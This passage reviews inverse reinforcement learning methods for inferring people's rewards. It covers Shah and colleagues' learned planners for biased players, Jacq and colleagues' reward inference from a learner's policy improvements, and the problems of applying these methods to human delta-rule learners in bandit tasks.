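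The researchers scored each method by having a perfect planner pursue the inferred rewards and calculating what share of the maximum true reward it earned. They also measured how often each method predicted the player's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. The table shows results averaged over the players.

| Observer's planner | Reward earned, players without noise | Reward earned, noisy players | Moves predicted |
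|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on rational players | 87% | 47% | 59% |
| Network trained on noisily rational players | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 60% |
| Network that starts near rational, then learns | 87% | 86% | 61% |
| Network that learns with no such start | 3% | 3% | 69% |
| Exact formula for rational planning | 96% | 48% | 24% |

Across all players, learning the planner earned 89.5% of the maximum with some known rewards and 86.4% with the near-rational start. Assuming noisy rationality earned 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality earned 67.0%. But for players without noise, learning was no better than assuming rationality, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest that these players usually ended up at the best square, which was enough to identify it. Learning helped most with noisy players who gave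 in to temptation. For them, the version with known rewards earned about 99%, compared with about 76% for assuming noisy rationality.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a neural network to plan is much larger than the benefit of learning the person's biases. For a rational player, the exact formula earned 98%, while both learning methods earned less than 90%. That comparison is fair only if the formula is roughly right, because with noisy players it earned about half as much as the learning methods. Better networks would also reduce the loss, as Shah and colleagues expected in 2019.

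The last column of the table is the most relevant to choice models. The network without a near-rational start predicted moves best for all 12 players, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Training had adjusted the planner and the rewards together without constraining what the rewards meant, so they could encode anything that helped predict moves. The exact formula predicted moves hardly better than guessing among the five possible moves, but it recovered the rewards best for players without noise. It predicted poorly partly because several moves in the mazes are often equally good, and the formula can't predict which one a player will take.

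Shah and colleagues' first method would suit laboratory data, where researchers usually know the rewards. But they assume that people plan the same way across tasks, which they call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### Choosers who are still learning

An observer who ignores learning can mistake a bandit player's early errors for preferences. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) use the learning as evidence of preferences. They imagine Bob watching Alice learn an unfamiliar board game. If Bob assumes her changes of strategy are improvements, he can work out what she is trying to achieve and perhaps play better than she does.

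They assume that the learner moves from an old policy π₁ to a new one π₂ by a soft policy improvement:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a)/α)

Q₁(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, plus a small bonus for randomness. The new policy therefore favours actions that would have worked well under the old one, and α sets how random the learner remains.

An observer who knows both policies can reverse this step. The logarithm of π₂ gives Q₁, apart from an unknown constant for each state. Q₁ combines the immediate reward with what the old policy would earn afterwards, so the observer has to remove the second part. The result is

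r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ × (average KL divergence from π₁ to π₂ in the states that a can lead to)

where γ is the discount factor. The inferred reward may differ from the true one, but both have the same best policy. In a bandit with only one state, the second term is the same for every option. The difference in reward between A and B is then simply α ln[π₂(A)/π₂(B)].

In a small grid world where the observer knew both policies exactly, this formula was enough to find the best policy, which scored 5.68, compared with 0.72 for the learner's own second policy. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer 1,000 sampled moves from each policy and tested learners that did not follow the assumed rule.

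| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than every learner except the Q-learner, where the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. However, Q-learning is the closest of the four to the delta rule that psychologists use to model human learning. The observer outperformed the learner on three of four simulated robot tasks. On the fourth, it did worse than the learner's first observed policy, possibly because the robot kept falling over early in training and the observer inferred that lying on the ground was a goal.

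### What would break with human learners

Applying the bandit formula to a delta-rule learner gives the wrong reward. Suppose both Q-values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the inverse temperature is 2 (α = 0.5). After one reward of 1 from A, Q_A is 0.5 and the log odds of choosing A are 1. The observer infers that A is worth only 0.5 more than B, because Q_A has moved only halfway to the true value.

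An observer who knows the learning rate can correct for this, but correction is harder with Eckstein and colleagues' Memory-ANN, where the effect of a payoff depends on earlier rewards. If a person becomes more sensitive to reward and the log odds for A rise from 1 to 2, the formula doubles A's inferred advantage, even though the payoffs haven't changed. An unchosen option can also become more attractive just because its value drifts back towards the starting level, and the observer would take this as a sign that it is rewarding.

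Two successive policies are no longer enough to infer the reward in this case, because the change between them also depends on a memory the observer can't see. The policies are also hard to estimate. Jacq and colleagues' observer saw 1,000 moves from each policy, whereas a person in a bandit task may change their policy after every choice.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes the same problem with a general update function, which takes the learner's current policy and the reward and returns the next policy. A fitted Memory-ANN could serve as a similar update function if the observer also tracked its memory. Researchers would train it on data from people playing for known points and then freeze it. For a new task with unknown rewards, such as snacks or pictures, they would search for the outcome values that give the frozen network the lowest NLL.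 This is Shah and colleagues' method for known rewards, except that a learning rule replaces the planner. The observer would have to infer all the outcome values together, because each reward can change the effect of later ones.

Existing bandit data would allow a first test on real people. Researchers could train the network on some participants, then, for the others, replace the points it sees with an arbitrary label for each range of payoffs. They could then check whether the inferred values rank the labels correctly. Unlike held-out NLL, this would directly measure how well the network recovers the rewards people were seeking.
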